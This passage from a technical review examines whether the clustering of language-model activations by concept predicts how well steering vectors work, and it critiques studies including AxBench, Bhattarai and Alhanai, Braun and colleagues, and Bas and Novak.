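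*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) made this precise with a version of the unconstrained features model. The model records which tokens follow each context in the training data. As training continues, the gap between these tokens' scores and those of all other tokens keeps growing. Score differences among the tokens that follow the context stay finite and match their relative frequencies. The part of the activation that produces the growing gap eventually dominates its direction, so activations for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the probabilities differ.

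A simple approximation in the paper also covers partial overlap. Take two contexts that each have s possible next tokens, m of them shared, and a vocabulary of V tokens. The cosine between their activations is then about

(m − s²/V) / (s − s²/V)

With 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 20 possible next tokens per context, the cosine between two contexts is 1 if they share all 20, 0.49 if they share 10, and −0.02 if they share none. If every context has only one possible next token, the cosine between contexts with different next tokens is −1/(V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size, as in a simplex ETF. Neural collapse is thus the special case in which no two classes overlap. In language, the possible next tokens of different contexts can overlap, which makes some pairs of contexts more similar than the equally spaced classes of a simplex.

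The theory assumes that a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens in its vocabulary, but real language models have fewer. In one of the paper's tests, a transformer with 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of only 104 tokens produced activations that closely resembled the prediction.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) ask which concepts would emerge from these overlaps. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell contains a 1 if the word can follow the context and a 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, they apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns, ordered by how much of the table each explains. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the activations.

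The simplest example uses sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a plant. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals. The sentences have no "animal" label, but the sets of words that follow "hunts in groups" and "grows roots" differ enough to produce the distinction. In a small transformer trained on these sentences, animals and plants became distinct by epoch 20, while finer distinctions such as "lives in water" took longer. For a simplified loss, the theory predicts that a pattern's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength.

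On more natural text, single patterns were mostly not interpretable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven of them, grouping words by whether each pattern was positive or negative. In word clouds of these groups, they recognised categories such as past-tense verbs, months and names. But a group defined by several signs has several flat boundaries, while a linear probe has only one. The theory is therefore better at explaining why related words cluster than why a given concept should be a single direction.

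It also depends on contexts that recur with different next tokens. Their more natural datasets used contexts of only a few words. Most long passages have a single observed next token, so the overlaps disappear. Explaining similarities between long passages requires the further assumption that networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations.

### Directions from hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, begin with the concepts instead of the words. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic, language and sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token. To predict the next token well, a model then has to work out which concepts are likely given x. They prove that, under certain conditions, its last-layer activation is approximately

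h(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket contains the log probability of every possible combination of concepts c. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The proof sets the model's formula for the probability of a token equal to the true probability and compares the two for many tokens. If the weight vectors of these tokens differ in enough directions, one can solve for h.

If two contexts differ only in a single two-valued concept, such as whether the text is in English or French, the difference between their activations always lies along the same direction. A linear probe can read the concept from that direction, and adding a vector along it changes the model's implied probability for the concept. The theorem thus links probing and steering without clustering.

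It also predicts spread along the concept's own direction. An activation's position on the French direction depends on the log-odds that the text is French, which are 0.4 at a probability of 60%, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. The activations for three French texts with these probabilities would therefore lie far apart.

The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. The context and next token together must almost determine the hidden concepts, and the tokens used in the proof must suggest nearly the same concepts. The second condition keeps the error in the formula small, but the matrix A is built from the same small differences between tokens, so the theorem doesn't show that the error is small compared with the effect of the concepts. A concept unrelated to the next token, both directly and through other concepts, gets no direction.

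Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theorem in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, using 27 pairs of examples that each differed in one concept. Each probe's direction lined up much more with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the researchers fitted the probes to the same pairs. With so few examples, a probe tends to point along the difference it was fitted to, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

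### Truth without a truth label

Truth is a useful test case because no training label marks a sentence as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. After a false claim, a model can then predict the next claim better by giving more probability to another false one.

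The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled each mentioned event as having happened or not. About 2.1% of the events had certainly not happened. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, both had certainly not happened, about twice the rate expected if the events were independent. But an article can truthfully report that an event didn't happen, so these labels are an imperfect stand-in for true and false statements.

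Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which each sequence contains two facts, such as two countries with their capitals. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. Knowing whether the first fact is correct lowers the loss on the second by up to the entropy of ρ, which is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.06 at ρ = 0.99. A one-layer transformer still learned to distinguish correct from random answers at ρ = 0.99. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500.

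The analysis of a simplified model suggests how this works. The network retrieves the correct answer and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, the two contributions mostly cancel, so the activation is shorter than for a false statement. A linear classifier cannot detect this difference from length alone, because false statements can differ from true ones in any direction. The model's normalisation step, which rescales activations to a fixed length, turns the difference in length into a difference in direction.

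For example, suppose every activation has a shared component of 1, and false statements add a component of length 2 at right angles to it, in a direction that depends on the fact. Normalising each activation to length 1 leaves the shared component at 1 for true statements but reduces it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for false ones. A flat boundary at 0.7 then separates them, even though the false statements point in many directions. In the trained one-layer models, too, probes worked only after normalisation.

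Small but otherwise ordinary transformers trained on real facts learned in the same order, with memorisation first and near-perfect separability at the final layer by the end. The facts again came in pairs that were both true or both false, so this result confirms that such pairing can produce a truth direction but does not show that ordinary text produces one. Fully trained models did not develop a truth direction when every fact in the artificial language was true.

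In the pretrained model Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual question was 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy from the middle layers on. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model could also react to false sentences by imitating their pattern, without representing truth as such. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

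### Separability that comes and goes

A concept can also become more or less separable within a single answer. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning work through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. For each intermediate result, they measured how many random dimensions they had to keep for a flat boundary to separate the activations for "true" from those for "false". The fewer dimensions this takes, the more robust the separation.

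Separation became much more robust just before the model wrote down an intermediate result, then quickly weakened. It strengthened again, though less strongly, when a later step required that result. The accuracy of ordinary linear probes, however, stayed high long after the computation. Separation rose and fell in the same way in two other models and in a task that used ordinary prose.

A measurement averaged over a whole text, like Abrahao's, would miss such changes. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model makes a concept strongly separable only when its computation uses that concept, which would leave more room for other concepts. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't show that the later computation depends on the increase in separation.

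### Collapse and fairness

The closest attempt to improve a language model's behaviour through neural collapse concerns gender bias. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared BERT with three versions that other researchers had trained to be less biased. They measured collapse on 425 gendered words, such as "mother" and "himself".

Of the four main measures, one for each part of neural collapse, only the uniformity of alignment between words' weight vectors and their mean activations improved in all three versions. The spread of this alignment across words fell from 0.096 to 0.070 in one version, and from about 0.06 to 0.056 in the other two. The CDNV improved in one version and got worse in the others, so the less biased models did not consistently have tighter clusters relative to the distances between their means. Xu and colleagues also tried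 a variant of the CDNV that divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between weight vectors instead of means. This variant improved in all three versions, but it can improve just because all the activations shrink.

Xu and colleagues then added a penalty on uneven alignment during further training. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and an unbiased model would score 50%. With the penalty, scores fell from 56.9% to 55.4%, 57.3% to 56.4% and 58.3% to 57.9%. On WinoBias, the models had to link pronouns to occupations. One version's accuracy score was 23.7 points higher for stereotypical sentences than for others, and the penalty reduced this gap to 16.9. The other versions improved less. Performance on general language tasks mostly stayed about the same.

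This is evidence that the penalty helps, but not that collapse does, because a model can satisfy the penalty by making every word equally misaligned, and the penalty doesn't act on the variance within classes. Another possible explanation comes from a plot of four words. With ordinary training, "himself" lay close to "father", while with the penalty each word formed its own cluster. If this holds more generally, separating individual words may reduce bias by weakening what words of the same gender have in common. That would make gender less prominent in the activations, while someone who wants to read or steer the concept would need it to be more prominent. Xu and colleagues did not fit probes for gender, so it is unknown how the penalty affects how easily gender can be read.

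## Does separation predict how well steering works?

If separation makes steering easier, the concepts that separate best in a model's activations should also respond best to steering vectors. Several groups have tested this. Most found the expected relation, but they measured separation in different ways, and one study found no relation.

### Steering a traffic forecaster

Taş and Wagner argue that steering vectors work only if activations cluster by concept, and they treat neural collapse as a sign of such clustering. They studied three transformers, RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR, that predict where a car, cyclist or pedestrian will go next. Each model takes in the road user's recent path, the map, the traffic lights and the surrounding traffic, and outputs six possible future paths with a confidence for each.

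Taş and Wagner divided motion into classes that people can name. Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate from 25 to 50 km/h and high above that, with a separate class for moving backwards. A path that turns by less than 15 degrees in total counts as straight. They defined similar classes for acceleration and type of road user. Linear probes learn to predict these classes from the forecasters' activations, but the forecasters never receive the classes as labels, and the probes' errors don't affect the forecasters' training.

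To build a steering vector for speed, Taş and Wagner subtracted activations for low speed from activations for high speed and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. In the best-calibrated version, setting the steering strength τ to −50 lowers the predicted speed by roughly 50%.

Steering can help when traffic differs from what the forecaster was trained on. Taş and Wagner imitated such traffic by slowing the future motion in one dataset by about half. The forecaster's best path missed the actual one by more than an allowed margin in 58% of cases without steering, and in 24% with the speed vector at τ = −50.

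Their only evidence that this depends on separability is one comparison between RedMotion models trained on two datasets, Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2, with paths of the same length.

| | Waymo | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the speed probe | 0.945 | 0.753 |
| Correlation between τ and the change in speed | 0.988 | 0.877 |
| R² | 0.969 | 0.275 |

The model with the better probe was easier to steer, but two data points can't establish a relation, and the datasets differ in other ways. For example, 24% of the motion in Argoverse 2 is backwards, compared with 4% in Waymo. The two vectors also came from different classes. Taş and Wagner used low and moderate speeds on Argoverse 2 because low and high speeds did not give good results. Even then, the vector could not reduce the predicted speed by more than 3%.

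The R² values exaggerate the difference in how linear the response is. If R² came from a line fitted to the data, it would equal the square of the correlation, which is 0.98 for Waymo and 0.77 for Argoverse 2. The reported 0.275 is much lower, so this R² apparently measures agreement with a fixed one-to-one line. A vector can then score low even if its effect is perfectly regular, because the effect is on a different scale. Another vector in the study had a correlation of 0.991 but an R² of −0.057, because it needed values of τ about 100 times smaller.

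The comparison is also not a test of neural collapse. The reported CDNVs, 0.95 for Waymo and 2.46 for Argoverse 2, are far from 0, and they may be wrong. For Waymo, Taş and Wagner list a within-class variance of 10.68 and a "mean distance norm" of 11.24. Their 0.95 is the first number divided by the second, but the CDNV divides by the squared distance. If 11.24 is the unsquared distance, the CDNV would be about 0.08 for Waymo and, by the same correction, 1.06 for Argoverse 2. The Argoverse 2 value also seems to come from a model given five seconds of past motion, while the model in the table was given 1.1 seconds.

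Comparisons within the Waymo model, which keep the data the same, fit the argument less well. Probes were about equally accurate after each of the three modules that process past motion, but the speed vector had an R² of 0.65 at the first module and 0.98 at the other two. The choice of classes mattered even more. When Taş and Wagner contrasted moderate with high speeds, instead of low with high, R² fell from 0.98 to −0.73. Low and moderate speeds are also neighbouring classes, yet they gave an R² of 0.99, so the closeness of neighbouring classes probably doesn't explain the drop.

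Separable concepts also don't always get distinct steering vectors. The vectors for higher speed, for acceleration and for changing a pedestrian into a vehicle all lay within 12 degrees of one another. Taş and Wagner expected this, since all three changes mean faster motion. But steering a forecast towards "vehicle" is then almost the same as steering it towards "fast", even though probes can tell the two concepts apart.

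### A clustering measure that predicts steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets, with 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. In the agreeableness dataset, for example, the model has to say whether it would make a statement about treating others with kindness.

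They computed the steering vector by taking the mean activation after answers that show the behaviour and subtracting the mean activation after answers that don't. On other questions from the same dataset, they added the vector at several strengths and measured how much higher the model scored the answer that shows the behaviour than the one that doesn't. Steerability is the slope of this score difference against steering strength.

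Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, whose length is the distance D between the two means, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two sides. This is the same ratio that determines how accurately one can estimate a steering vector:

SNR = D² / (Var₊ + Var₋) = 1 / (2 × CDNV)

The study's best predictor therefore measures how tightly two classes cluster. Ranking behaviours by CDNV would give rank correlations of the same size but opposite sign.

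The two classes are the two sides of a concept the researchers chose. A language model's training classes are next tokens, so its activations could cluster tightly by next token and still have a low SNR for agreeableness. The result supports the idea that clustering by concept helps with steering, but it doesn't show that neural collapse helps.

The table shows correlations with steerability. Each data point is one dataset at one layer. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough for a flat boundary to separate the two sides. Chun and colleagues also used it to measure separability during reasoning.

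| Model | SNR | SNR, rank correlation | Manifold capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The SNR accounted for 48% to 67% of the variation in steerability, depending on the model. In all six models, it correlated with steerability more strongly than manifold capacity did, so tight clustering was a better predictor than linear separability. This makes sense because this kind of steering always uses the line between the two sides' means, while a probe can use any direction that separates them.

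Some layers might show better separation and steering for every behaviour, and some behaviours might be easier to separate and steer at every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for each possibility. The correlation across all models was 0.74 when they compared behaviours at the same layer. It was also 0.74 when they compared layers for the same behaviour, though the rank correlation was only 0.56. The SNR may therefore be somewhat more useful for choosing which behaviour to steer than for choosing the layer.

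Part of the correlation could come from vector length. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not rescale their vectors, so at the same strength a longer vector pushes the activation further, which tends to make the slope steeper. Squared length is also the numerator of the SNR. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models it correlated at only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full SNR correlated at 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore can't explain the results for Llama, but it may explain much of those for Qwen and Gemma. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much.

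### Recovering a known direction

A high SNR might predict steerability because it indicates that the steering vector points in the right direction. Nobody knows the right direction in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this on artificial activations. Each activation is the sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 other features, drawn at random from a much larger set. The target feature is slightly stronger in the positive activations than in the negative ones. They estimated the difference of means from 400 pairs of activations and computed its cosine with the target feature's direction.

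Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the SNR and this cosine was 0.91. The SNR was weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction.

The formula for how spread adds error to an estimated direction implies most of this, because the cosine depends only on the SNR and the number of examples. With 400 examples per side, the cosine is about 0.71 at an SNR of 0.0025, 0.89 at 0.01 and 0.99 at 0.1. Above 0.1, a higher SNR hardly improves the direction. If two real behaviours both have an SNR above 0.1 and one is much easier to steer, random error in the vector can't be the reason.

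The artificial data also contain no systematic bias, because the two sides differ on average only in the target feature. If real angry texts are also shorter than the calm ones, the two sides may separate very well mostly because of length, and you can't tell this from a high SNR.

### Examples pushed the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted how often steering has the opposite of the intended effect, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. In one dataset, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the target behaviour is to prefer the immediate reward. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means from 250 questions and tested it as a steering vector on 500 others.

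Steering helped on average, but it moved the score difference away from the intended answer for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to produce a share of about 50%.

To measure separation, they projected the activations onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

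The m's are the means of the projected activations and the v's are their variances. d′ also measures clustering, since d′² is 1 divided by the directional CDNV. If the noise is normally distributed, a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies 2.3% of activations at d′ = 4 and 31% at d′ = 1.

Steering had larger effects on datasets with a higher d′ and pushed fewer of their questions the wrong way. The two sides formed separate groups along the line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped considerably in the least steerable ones.

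*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study, compared the six most steerable datasets with the six least steerable, using seven types of prompt to build the steering vectors. In the most steerable datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on between 10% and 23% of questions, depending on the prompt type. In the least steerable, it did so on about half, and with some prompt types the average effect was negative. So steering fails fairly often on individual questions, even for the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

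Steering adds the same vector to every activation, however scattered the activations are. If all later layers were linear, this would change the score of answer A relative to answer B equally for every question. But the intended answer is A for some questions and B for others, so steering would help with one group and harm the other. To steer towards the behaviour itself, the vector has to raise A's relative score on some questions and B's on others. Whether it does depends on how the later layers combine the vector with the original activation.

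Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction. Their evidence is that steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the similarity of these directions predicted steerability almost as well as the SNR, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

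Random error in the vectors is a less likely explanation. In most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The 500 pairs include the 150, which inflates the cosine. Allowing for this overlap, a vector from the usual 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.95 with the true average difference, so more data would improve most of these vectors only slightly.

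There is also probably no single right direction to recover. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines with each other between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. Some of the difference arises because only some prompts already include an answer, so the model is at a different point in its computation. But even among vectors from prompts that include an answer, the cosine was as low as 0.25.

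Braun also tested whether behaviours that are hard to steer are hard to separate in general, or only along the difference of means. Braun tried two other directions, one from a logistic regression probe and one from linear discriminant analysis, which takes the shape of the clusters into account. Along both, the two sides no longer overlapped, or hardly did, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer.

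This would mean that a probe can detect a behaviour that the steering vector barely changes. However, Braun seems to have fitted these directions to the same 1,000 activations used to measure the separation. With 4,096 dimensions, even randomly labelled activations could then look separable, so only held-out examples would show whether the separation is real.

### A study that found no relation

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that separation did not predict success. The behaviours included personality traits, deception, writing in capital letters, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. For each one, they took the difference of means at layer 15 between 100 prompts that encourage the behaviour and 100 that don't. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, from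 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and this score was −0.045, and the rank correlation was −0.12.

The measure of separation ignores spread because it is the raw difference between the two sets of examples, not divided by the variance. If two behaviours both have means 10 units apart, but the variance of each set is 50 for the first behaviour and 1,000 for the second, the raw difference is the same while the SNR is 1 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The description of the measure is also inconsistent. In one place it is the difference in activations, and in another it is the difference in behaviour scores, which wouldn't measure the activations.

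The missing spread could explain part of the conflict. In the same model, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of −0.03 between the squared distance alone and steerability on their personality datasets, which agrees with part of Bas and Novak's null result. But their rank correlation was 0.49, while Bas and Novak's was −0.12. With only 50 behaviours, the latter is uncertain by about 0.28 in either direction, so its upper end is about 0.16, still below 0.49. The comparison is imperfect because Bhattarai and Alhanai combined all layers and Bas and Novak used only one, but there is probably another cause.

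Raw distance is also misleading because noise makes it longer. With n examples per side, the expected squared length of the estimated vector is

D² × (1 + 1/(n × SNR))

At an SNR of 0.05, increasing the number of examples per side from 10 to 100 reduces the estimated squared length from 3 times the true value to 1.2 times, and raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.58 to 0.91, as in the earlier example. Bas and Novak likewise found that as they added examples, the raw distance shrank but steering improved. They took this as further evidence that separation is a poor predictor of steering, but we would also expect this if the vectors were becoming less noisy.

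How steering is scored could matter as much as the separation. Bas and Novak measured how strongly the steered text showed a behaviour, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much the model's preference changed. A model that is already agreeable would score high for agreeableness on Bas and Novak's measure even if the steering vector did nothing.

Bas and Novak also found that answers became less coherent as they increased the steering strength, while behaviour scores rose and then fell. At the same strength setting, a longer steering vector pushes the activation further, so a well-separated behaviour could pass its peak sooner and get a lower score. In multiple-choice tests, the model only has to choose between given answers, so incoherent text doesn't lower the score.

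Mixing different kinds of behaviour may also hide a relation between separation and steering success. Steered answers scored 91 on average for personality traits but only 51 for public figures. Prompts about Marie Curie might separate clearly from other prompts, but adding the difference between the two groups' activations doesn't supply the facts of her life. One could check whether separation predicts success within each category, but 50 behaviours in five categories would leave few data points for each.

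The null result is good evidence against using raw distance to predict the quality of steered text, but not much evidence for or against using the SNR. The studies by Bhattarai and Alhanai and by Braun and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Earlier work found that multiple-choice and free-text tests generally agree, but nobody has yet shown that the SNR predicts how well steering works in free text.

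### When steering starts to work during training

Following one model through training avoids some of the problems of comparing different behaviours. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Crystal, a language model with about seven billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They briefly trained each copy on dialogues so that it could hold a conversation, then tried to steer it towards six emotions.

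For anger, they collected activations from short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line, and from scenarios for other emotions. They used the first principal component of the differences between the two sets as the steering vector, added it to the top ten layers, and asked ChatGPT to rate how angry the answers sounded.

The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger before that when prompted to, so being able to produce a concept is not enough for steering to work. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of pretraining.

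She et al. attribute this to increasing linear separability. They took the inner product of the steering vector with activations from new scenarios. For anger, these values looked like noise until 48% of the way through pretraining, and after 68% they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. The first principal component also explained a growing share of the variation in the differences.

Neither measure shows separation directly. An inner product shows how far an activation lies along the vector, but not how far the opposite examples lie from it or how much each side varies. A better test would be to compute the SNR or a probe's held-out accuracy at every stage. The sharp rise might also depend on the steering strength, which was the same at every stage. If activations grow or shrink during training, a fixed strength becomes relatively weaker or stronger. She et al. note that the best strength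 differed considerably between Crystal and another model, Amber.

Almost everything about a language model improves during training, so it's not surprising that two measures rise together. The order in which the emotions became steerable is more informative. Emotions that became steerable earlier also tended to have steering vectors that changed abruptly earlier, and they seemed to form more distinct clusters in plots of the activations. But this is weak evidence, because there were only six emotions and three of them were barely steerable.

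They also built vectors from right and wrong answers to questions on science, common sense and reading. Adding these vectors reduced accuracy in early copies of the model and increased it in later ones. On two of the four question sets, accuracy improved only in the final copy. This test doesn't rely on ChatGPT's ratings, and it again suggests that steering starts to work late.

This timing differs from when clustering by next token occurs. In the Pythia models Abrahao measured, broad categories of tokens were most distinct within the first thousand training steps and then became looser. Crystal is a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to think a concept becomes steerable when the model's token categories form.

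### What the correlations leave open

Separation and steerability could be correlated because both depend on the quality of the dataset. If the questions express a behaviour clearly, the two sides separate well and steering also works well on the test questions. If the questions are ambiguous, both measures fall. In that case, tightening the clusters would not by itself improve steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third variable of this kind could explain their results.

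Another possible predictor of how well steering works is whether the steering direction affects the model's output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this by passing activations from intermediate layers straight to the model's last stage, which scores the possible next tokens. Billa measured how often the right token scored highest at each layer and used the rate from the best layer. This method requires no trained probe.

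Billa compared this measure with the largest effect of steering on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For a set of questions about continents, the right token came first about 70% of the time, and in Llama 8B steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the right token came first less than 5% of the time, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

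The correlation is higher than for the SNR, but the test is also easier to pass, because both the predictor and the outcome depend on how the last stage scores the same tokens, and in one of the main models steering worked only in late layers, where little computation remains. It's less clear how to apply the measure to agreeableness, which has no single token. Still, the measure offers a reason why steering can fail for a concept that a classifier can recover, which is that the model's output doesn't depend on the steered direction in the right way.

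Billa also shows that a mixed set of concepts can easily hide a relation. In a first comparison, the questions differed in format and number of possible answers, and the rank correlation was only 0.18. The strong correlation appeared once all concepts had two answers, similar numbers of examples and consistent wording. Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours were much more varied than Billa's first set.

Measuring the SNR and Billa's score for the same concepts would show whether one still predicts steerability once the other is known. To test whether clustering causes better steering, researchers would have to change the clustering. They could train the early layers of a language model to reduce the spread on each side of a concept, while keeping the later layers fixed and the distance between the two means the same. If steering with the same vector then became more reliable, tighter clusters would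 be the likely cause. If steering did not become more reliable, a high SNR would still help people choose which concepts to steer, but there would be no point in training models to increase it.

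## Where probes succeed and steering fails

As the experiments with withheld labels showed, a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a language model has two coordinates that are both 1 for French text and 0 for English text, and its later layers use only the first. A probe can identify French perfectly from either one. Adding 1 to the first coordinate makes the model continue an English text in French, while adding 1 to the second changes nothing. Since the two coordinates agree on every text, observing them can't tell us which one the model uses, so we have to change one and look at the output.

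Steering is an intervention of this kind, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a causality test for probes. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies the test to models that take in both images and text, checking whether steering with a difference-of-means vector changes the captions they write. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because steering may fail only because the vector had the wrong length or was added at the wrong layer. Even a success shows only that the direction can affect the output, not that the model normally relies on it. To test for that reliance, one would remove the direction from the model's activations on texts that contain the concept and see whether the output changes.

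### Detection and steering scored separately

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method that needed training used 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Some texts without the concept are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while a vector pushes it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three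 grades, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Some of the methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few features. In the simplest version, an encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder rebuilds x as W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the entries of f, so most entries are zero or close to it for any given text. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec can serve as a steering vector. Language models then write a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it.

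The table shows averages over both models and all layers tested.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

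For detection, prompting means asking a language model to rate the text, and for steering it means adding an instruction to the prompt. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both tasks.

The top four methods detect concepts about equally well, but the best steering score among them is nine times the worst. Across all nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.33. The two autoencoder rows are the cleanest comparison, since both use the same set of features. Choosing the feature that detects the concept best, instead of the one with the matching label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

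A linear probe probably steers worse than a difference of means because the probe uses whatever helps it classify. In the earlier example with shared noise, the concept changes only the first coordinate, but the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore also lower the second coordinate.

These results are compatible with the correlations between separation and steerability, because those correlations compare different concepts using one method, while AxBench compares different methods on the same concepts. A concept that separates well may be easier to steer than one that doesn't, even if the direction that separates it best is a poor steering vector. Detection is also fairly easy in AxBench, where a classifier that only counts words and uses no activations scored 0.914.

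### Vectors with the opposite effect

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in the text, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each head, they computed a difference of means for concepts such as truthfulness and a preference for immediate rewards. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked examples of wealth-seeking above other examples 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

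Braun and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some individual questions, mostly for behaviours with poor class separation. Here the average effect is reversed, even though the classes are well separated.

For example, suppose a concept raises the output of one head by 3 and that of another by 1, and the model's final preference is the first output minus the second. The concept then raises the preference by 2, and a probe can detect it perfectly from either head's output. But steering the second head towards the concept lowers the preference.

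Torop and colleagues don't explain what causes the reversal in real models, but they can often detect it without generating any text. They steer one head and check whether later heads that detect the concept respond as if the concept had become more or less present. This check correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as normal or reversed. They had picked the 90 as clear cases, three of each kind for every combination of model and concept, so the sample doesn't show how common reversed vectors are. In a more practical test, they applied the check to a popular method that steers the heads with the best detection scores. Flipping the sign for heads that looked reversed improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

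### Side effects on other concepts

Steering can also change unintended concepts along with the intended one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

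Each linear probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than guessing for the others. Most sparse autoencoder features also responded to only one concept, although predicting a concept as accurately as possible generally took about ten features.

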